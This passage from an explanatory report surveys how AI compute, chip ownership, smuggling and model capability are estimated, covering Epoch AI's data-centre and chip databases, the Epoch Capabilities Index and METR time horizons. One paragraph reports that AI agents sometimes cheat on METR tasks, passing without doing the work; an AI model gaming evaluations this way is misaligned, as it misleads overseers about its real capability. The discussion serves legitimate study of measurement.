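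Other chips provide very different amounts of computing capacity per megawatt. The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the highest IT power of any known site, at 1,037 MW, but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, or 79,000 per 100 MW. Someone who assumed that Amazon's chips were as efficient as Abilene's would overestimate New Carlisle's computing capacity by more than half.

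The H100-equivalent measures chips by their top speed and leaves out differences in memory and software, which can matter a lot for particular jobs. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck, and less accurate for running finished models.

### How accurate the site estimates are

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases, it compared the model's result with a different estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the result was 77% to 118% of that reference value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using those reference values, so the model may be less accurate at a new site. A further analysis suggests that estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

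When several sources exist, Epoch AI staff compare them. For each building at Stargate Abilene, they had six estimates of total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. Analysts studying Microsoft's site in Wisconsin mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size. The model then gave 1.5 GW, a figure so absurd for a building of that size that they found the mistake. A smaller error of the same kind might have looked plausible.

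The model doesn't work on the standard buildings of Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips. These buildings can contain tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside, so for now Epoch AI's staff have to rely on other evidence. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results mostly support the Federation on power, but Heim and Pilz were right about the type of chip, which Epoch AI usually has to infer from the owner's purchases.

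Estimates for individual sites can also change between editions. In a table from June 2026, Epoch AI put Meta's Prometheus at about 760,000 H100-equivalents, which made it the largest site in the world at the end of May. In the later ranking that includes Abilene at full size, Prometheus isn't among the top five, although the fifth site has only 637,000. Epoch AI doesn't explain the omission in the ranking, but it may have lowered the estimate or divided the campus into separate sites. The June table also contains a leftover test entry with the same figures as Google's Omaha site, so anyone who adds up the whole table counts Omaha twice.

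The growth of the largest sites is clearer than their exact ranking. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (about 2.3-fold a year). Most of the difference should come from newer chips, which do more operations per watt.

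### Horinger and the view into China

Nearly all the examples so far come from the United States, where companies file public permits and disclose a good deal to investors. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, about which outsiders have much less information. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, puts it at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. It cites satellite images, the cooling model, company disclosures, and what is known about the supply and efficiency of Huawei's chips, but no permits.

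By this estimate, Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2, the top-ranked site in the world, but only 7% of its computing capacity. Colossus 2 is in Memphis and belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The percentages differ because Horinger gets less computing from the same amount of power. Epoch AI estimates that it gets about 48,000 H100-equivalents from 100 MW, compared with about 118,000 at Colossus 2. Horinger is thought to use Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. If it uses other chips, the 7% figure could be wrong even if the power estimate is right.

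Epoch AI calculates its cost estimate of $6.4 billion by multiplying the 170 MW by about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a rate it applies everywhere. The estimate therefore adds no independent evidence and doesn't reflect Chinese prices.

The study shows that outsiders can make a reasonable estimate for a large Chinese data centre once they know where it is, but not how many others they have missed. The June table put Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger has now, so the 7% doesn't compare the most powerful Chinese site with the most powerful American one. Horinger's future growth is even less certain. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but also mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

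### How much of the world the database covers

The database opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) credits them with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, a share it gives as about 15%. By 16 September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of world capacity. On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%.

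The interval is so wide because both parts of the fraction are estimates:

coverage = computing capacity at the listed sites ÷ computing capacity in the world

Nobody has counted the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI bases the world total on its own estimates of chip sales. If those estimates are too high, the database covers a larger share of the world's chips than calculated. The increase from 44% to 46% is tiny compared with this uncertainty.

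Chips also take time to install after they are sold. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter article, estimates that about 16 million of them were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. If the listed sites had contained 6 million H100-equivalents at that point, they would have covered 30% of the total sold, 38% of those in operation assuming a three-month delay, or 50% assuming a six-month delay.

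Unlisted sites may also differ in kind from listed ones. Small data centres, under 100 MW each, attract less attention but could add up to a significant share of the total. The database is probably reliable for tracking how big the largest sites have become, at least in the United States, but much less reliable for estimating each country's share of the world's chips.

Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters (groups of AI chips that work together) has the same problem to a greater degree. Its more than 500 entries come mainly from company statements and the press, without the satellite checks. The paper that introduced it, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China 15%, while the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan had only marginal roles. A technology news site reports that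 Epoch AI estimates the dataset covers only 10–20% of world performance. The true national shares could therefore be quite different if companies in one country disclose less than those in another.

### Counting chips through sales

Sales figures can include chips in data centres that nobody has located, because the seller still earned revenue from them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports to estimate that cumulative sales had passed 15 million H100-equivalents.

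Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing capacity, so its figures matter most. Epoch AI estimates the number of each chip with a simple division:

chips sold = revenue from that chip ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter, but it doesn't consistently split the revenue by chip, and customers negotiate their own prices. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate each chip's share of the revenue and its price. For 2024 it assumes the H100 and its upgraded version, the H200, sold for $25,000 to $32,000 each. The same revenue would mean 28% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one.

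Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China up to October. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. It was about 8% too high for the older chips and 15% too low for the newer ones, which is a good result for an estimate based on revenue.

Estimates for companies other than Nvidia are based on less evidence. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending on them from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. It then divides that figure by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates, which makes the count of Chinese-made chips harder to check than the count of Nvidia's.

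Counting chips alone would understate the growth in computing capacity. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the computing capacity shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The capacity sold each quarter by all the makers combined grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia began to sell the H100 in large numbers after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

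The 2.5-fold rate is the annual growth in new capacity. The total stock grew faster, roughly tripling in 2025, according to the newsletter article from Epoch AI. After a surge in sales, the stock can grow faster than sales for a while because the additions are large relative to the hardware already in place. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock should eventually settle at about the same rate.

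### From owners to users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) breaks down AI chips by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Nvidia has said that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half between companies, then compares the result with each company's total investment. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13%, a judgement that seems reasonable.

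The databases also depend on each other. Epoch AI estimates xAI's holdings from its database of data centres, and it often infers the chips in a data centre from what the owner has bought. To avoid circularity, it uses only the ownership data that doesn't already come from the data centre database. Even so, agreement between the two databases on xAI doesn't confirm either one.

Ownership is still some distance from use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, while Google rents out much of what it owns. For the five best-equipped American developers, Epoch AI estimates the capacity available for research, training and inference in December 2025 as follows:

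| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The widths of the intervals reflect what each company has disclosed. OpenAI has published the power capacity it uses, which rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Most of SpaceXAI's chips were in two Memphis data centres that Epoch AI had studied closely. Google and Meta own many chips, but outsiders don't know how many are used by their AI laboratories and how many are used for cloud customers or advertising. Part of the evidence for Anthropic is an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity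 at 1.4 GW.

Epoch AI calculates the intervals by giving each uncertain quantity, such as the price of renting a chip, a range of likely values, drawing from those ranges many times, and reporting the middle 90% of the results (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the ranges involve guesswork.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 31% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025, 38% of the capacity in operation if installation takes three months, and 51% if it takes six. Epoch AI concludes that these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, but this depends partly on how long installation takes. The figures also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, which could raise each developer's total by about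 25%.

The rest goes to smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and other uses of AI such as biology, robotics, image generation and social media recommendations. Total chip sales are therefore only a rough guide to the resources behind frontier models. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share rose.

This can't continue indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world capacity and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* suggest that Anthropic in particular is still gaining, with its spending on computing growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

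### The missing exports from Malaysia

Sales records show that a company bought a chip, but the chip may not stay where the seller sent it. This matters because the United States has banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips in its ownership figures. The world total should still include them, because somebody paid Nvidia for them, but they are probably counted under an owner outside China.

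Trade records can help because both the exporting and the importing country should record each shipment. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI concluded in September 2026 that this $3.2 billion gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smuggling would explain the pattern well. An exporter who is breaking US rules has a reason to hide the shipment from Malaysian customs, while the buyer in China has much less reason to hide its arrival. If the whole gap consisted of H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, a typical list price, it would amount to roughly 90,000 chips, with slightly more computing capacity than Epoch AI estimates for Horinger.

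But the records don't prove that the missing exports were AI chips. Tom's Hardware points out that customs codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Some of the trade may also be in servers made in Malaysia. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled servers in the state of Johor since 2023 and that the American company Super Micro's new plant there can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. Local production explains why China would import servers from Malaysia, but not by itself why Malaysia has no record of most of them.

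Differences in record-keeping could explain part of the gap between Malaysia's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Malaysia. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are being sent. If a factory in Johor sends a server to a dealer in Singapore, who then sells it to a company in Shanghai, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore and China an import from Malaysia. Both records would be correct, but the server would add to the gap. Investigators need evidence about particular shipments to distinguish such cases from smuggling.

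C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched government and trade documents for shipments of chips diverted to China. It covered six months of government records, counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the number diverted. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. The import figure alone doesn't show that any of those chips went to China. Named shipments are stronger evidence than a gap in national totals, but there are far fewer of them, so the two methods work best together.

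### Who is using the chips

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. If they are true, the trade records would contain nothing unusual, because no server entered China. Epoch AI leaves such arrangements out of its smuggling estimate, and notes that US export rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing capacity abroad, with some restrictions.

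Even excellent satellite images and a correct power estimate don't show whose models run in a data centre. Outsiders can learn that only if a company discloses it or a law makes the owner report it. DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor, has the fifth-highest IT power of any known site, at 473 MW, but Epoch AI's June table of data centres lists neither the owner nor the user of its chips.

A data center's user can also change. xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis for its own models, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the entire site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The June table applies the current user to every date, so it lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in its entries for 2024. A researcher who used the table to estimate past computing capacity would credit Anthropic with capacity it didn't have at the time.

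Finding out what the chips are doing is even harder. The same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and satellite images of a data center's roof don't show which it is doing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, but it based this on reported figures about the company's spending, not on any record of its chips.

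## Turning public test results into measures of capability

Finding out what a model can do requires testing it, because records of chips and training runs don't show this. The public record now contains well over a thousand benchmark scores, but few of them allow comparisons over more than a few years, because the tests become too easy for newer models. To allow longer comparisons, Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model, and METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete.

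### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is no use for comparing models if they all score near 0% or all score near 100%. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to become saturated, meaning that scores approach the upper limit, within one to three years.

AI models came close to a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, 14 months after its release. When it came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all its tiers, and Tier 4 shrank to 43 problems. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

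Models clearly got much better at mathematics in those 14 months, but the two scores don't show how much better. They come from different sets of problems, and a model can't get credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. Even a model far stronger than GPT-6 Astra could beat the second score by at most 2.4 percentage points.

### A common scale for models and tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links the scores from old tests to those from new ones. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who adapted a technique that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

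score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI one of 0.21. For GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, the expected score on WeirdML is:

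1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) ≈ 59%

The same calculation for other scores shows what the slope does:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |

ARC-AGI separates models close to its own difficulty more sharply, but it saturates sooner.

Two models don't need a test in common for the method to compare them, as long as other models connect their tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model C scores 60% on a hard one. Only model B has taken both, scoring 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If the easy test has a difficulty of 0 and both slopes are 1, A's capability is 0, and the rest follows from turning the formula round:

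capability of B = 0 + ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2

difficulty of the hard test = 2.2 − ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 3.6

capability of C = 3.6 + ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 4.0

C comes out 4 units ahead of A, but the result depends heavily on B's scores. If B's developer had trained it on questions from the easy test, and B would otherwise have scored 80% on that test, repeating the calculation with 80% would put C only 3.2 units ahead.

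With real data, many models connect each pair of tests, and the slopes are unknown too, so a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The ECI used 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, paid for the original paper, and two of its researchers helped write it. But Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

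The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the differences between them unchanged, and so every predicted score would stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead shifts and stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A score of 140 is therefore halfway between those two models. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

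### What a single number hides

A model is better at some tasks than others, so a single number can only approximate its results. Ho and colleagues found that this approximation works fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The two companies may have had different priorities. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI but excel in its own field.

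The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any questions.

Developers can aim for high scores on well-known tests and publish the results that make them look good. To limit this, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has an ECI of 157.3, a level that the best closed models passed between February and March. That suggests a lag of four to six months, but the true lag is longer if benchmark optimisation has inflated Kimi K3's score.

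Even in an openly documented comparison, the models may not be scored on the same tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Agents' Last Exam test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's model was scored on all 122 tasks and Anthropic's on only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

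### The pace since 2024

Ho and colleagues searched their series for a change of pace and found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the two rates correspond to roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a similar rate, about 15 points a year since April 2024, which is some 90% faster than before.

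The statistical evidence for this speed-up is weaker than the figures suggest. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The method was designed to detect a doubling of the pace, and the increase in the real data fell just short, at 1.95 times. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

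Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the faster progress, although the first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated change. Either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since those first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But the two groups cover different years, and the non-reasoning series ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so some of the gap may come from other improvements made since.

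The best score has risen at a steady pace since September 2024. It rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the next ten months, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's table at the start of September 2026 with 162.5. Later that month GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 167.

Small differences in score between leading models mean little. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro for the top spot, 161 to 160. In Epoch AI's September table, the two models' 90% intervals overlap almost completely, at 159.3–165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 159.0–164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

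The scores had also moved between June and September, to 162.5 and 161.7. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. The score of OpenAI's o3-pro fell from 148.75 in an earlier edition to 147.51. The anchors can also shift. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, but a later table assigns it to the high setting. Anyone studying a trend should therefore take all the scores from the same edition.

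Combining capability scores with training compute makes it possible to estimate how much of the progress came from better methods. Ho and colleagues used this formula, in which F is a model's training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation had the same training recipe but different amounts of compute. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of:

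e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier language models grew fivefold a year, which by the same formula adds 0.168 × ln(5) ≈ 0.27 units a year. Compute and better methods would then have contributed about equally. But the estimate of k varies so much between the three Llama generations that the factor of 6 could be anything from 1 to 50.

### Measuring capability in human working time

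An ECI score has no everyday meaning. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, because it compares AI models with people doing the same tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task.

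An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

For example, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Its odds are 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 (67%) at two hours, and 4 to 1 (80%) at one hour. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, which is a more useful figure for anyone who needs reliable work.

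An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

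### One dataset, three doubling times

METR's original finding in March 2025 was that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimates in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170. The results depend strongly on the first year of the window. The last column below applies each rate to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes when METR tested it with the new tasks:

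| Models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Horizon one year after Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6× | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× | 93 hours |

A forecast based on data from 2024 onward is nearly five times as high after one year as a forecast based on data from 2019 onward. Shorter windows may capture a real acceleration, but they contain fewer models, so each model has more influence on the result.

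The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models on its new tasks, and kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Lowering older models' scores and raising newer models' scores makes growth look faster, even though no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

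### Running out of long tasks

All three projections in the table are above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The current tasks therefore can't show which projection was right.

To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The update raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Timing long tasks is expensive because each attempt means paying a skilled professional for a day or more of work.

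The consequences were already visible in February 2026, when METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee concludes that nobody could tell if the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. In May, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and added the warning about its upper limit. As of mid-August, it had added no other model to its tracker.

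Another problem is that agents sometimes cheat, getting a passing score without doing the task, so METR searches for such attempts and has several people review them. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three different values depending on how it scored the cheating, and it didn't consider the results robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. If METR counts it as a failure, it may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. Leaving out the attempt avoids both errors but removes data, which is already scarce for the longest tasks.

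### Do the two measures confirm each other?

The ECI and the time horizon both show rapid progress that sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues also found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At a gain of 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is between METR's estimates of the doubling time since 2023 and since 2024.

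This agreement is some evidence that neither trend is an accident of one set of tests, but the two measures aren't fully independent. Both rely on well-defined problems that a computer can mark, which are also the easiest kind for developers to train on. If AI has improved faster at such problems than at other work, both measures would overstate progress. The public record also depends heavily on these two organisations, and for time horizons on METR alone.

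In autumn 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic that drew partly on the ECI. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports its main finding, that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval 1.3 to 3 times). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models. With public models alone, Mowshowitz says, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate. That would fit the steady trend in the public ECI scores, so those scores can't rule out faster progress inside the companies.

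### From test scores to work and danger

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. The second objection matters more for the level of the horizon than for its growth. If the people METR timed took twice as long as typical experts on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because most of the long tasks have no human timings.

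The first objection is harder to answer, and METR largely accepts it. METR's tasks rarely penalise mistakes and never involve working with others. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when a person judges the whole piece of work than when an automatic test checks it. The people METR times also start without background knowledge, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire than by an experienced employee.

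Evidence from inside companies supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This is a serious reason to doubt forecasts of automation based on those extrapolations. But four months is a short period, and employees may give a better model harder work, which would hide some of its improvement.

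A model's economic effects also depend on its speed and price, which the ECI leaves out. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. For many businesses, the lower cost could matter more than the extra points.

A general score is also a poor measure of danger, because a model's ECI can rise when it improves at mathematics, even if it gets no better at breaking into computer systems. Epoch AI publishes a separate ECI for cybersecurity, which includes many tests that the general index omits, and UK AISI and CAISI make their own measurements. Even a high score on a relevant test doesn't show who can use the model, whether its safeguards work or how well its targets can defend themselves.

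## What the public record leaves out

Compute estimates and time horizons each show a trend, but forecasters would also like to know how much a tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the tasks that models can complete. In 2026 the researcher Fabricio Costa set out to forecast AI milestones and found that the public data couldn't support the analysis required. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes what was missing.

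### Seven models with both numbers

Costa selected 62 AI models, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, some because the analysis needed their records and others because they were important when they came out. Costa then coded 144 dated events, up to 12 August 2026, for these models and the tests behind their scores. The events were 62 releases, 62 benchmark results, and 20 others such as corrections to a test. The compute figures came mostly from Epoch AI.

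Training compute is known for 43 of the 62 models, which sounds like good coverage. But all 35 open-weight models have a figure, while 19 of the 27 closed ones don't, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. METR's time horizons have the opposite gap. They exist for 26 models, all of them closed. The two records therefore barely overlap:

| | Compute and time horizon | Compute only | Time horizon only |
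|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight models | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Seven models are very few for estimating how compute affects the time horizon. They are also clustered in time, and Costa points out that a line fitted to them can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better algorithms or data.

The audit is a single-author preprint, and its percentages describe only the 62 selected models. Costa lists four known models that the sample leaves out. The zero for open-weight models may also be due to the sample. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones, both fitted to METR data, so METR has apparently tested some open-weight models. Including them would probably add a few models to the seven, but it wouldn't fill the gap for recent closed models, which matter most for a forecast.

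### Most of the results come from METR

Costa also counted where the evidence came from. Of the record's 71 quantitative results, excluding releases, 52 (73%) come from METR's updated time horizons and only six from peer-reviewed publications. Sixteen sources appear at least once, but Costa calculates that the evidence is about as varied as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally.

The 73% figure probably overstates how much the record depends on METR. METR publishes a 50% and an 80% horizon for each model, and its 52 results are exactly twice the 26 models that have horizons. Costa seems to have counted two points on the same curve as two results. If each model were counted once, METR would account for 26 of 45 results, or 58%.

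That is still more than half, and the results share the same tasks and curve-fitting method. METR's curve-fitting mistake, for example, inflated the time horizons of many recent models at once. A second group with its own tasks might have noticed that its results differed from METR's.

### Joining an old test to a new one

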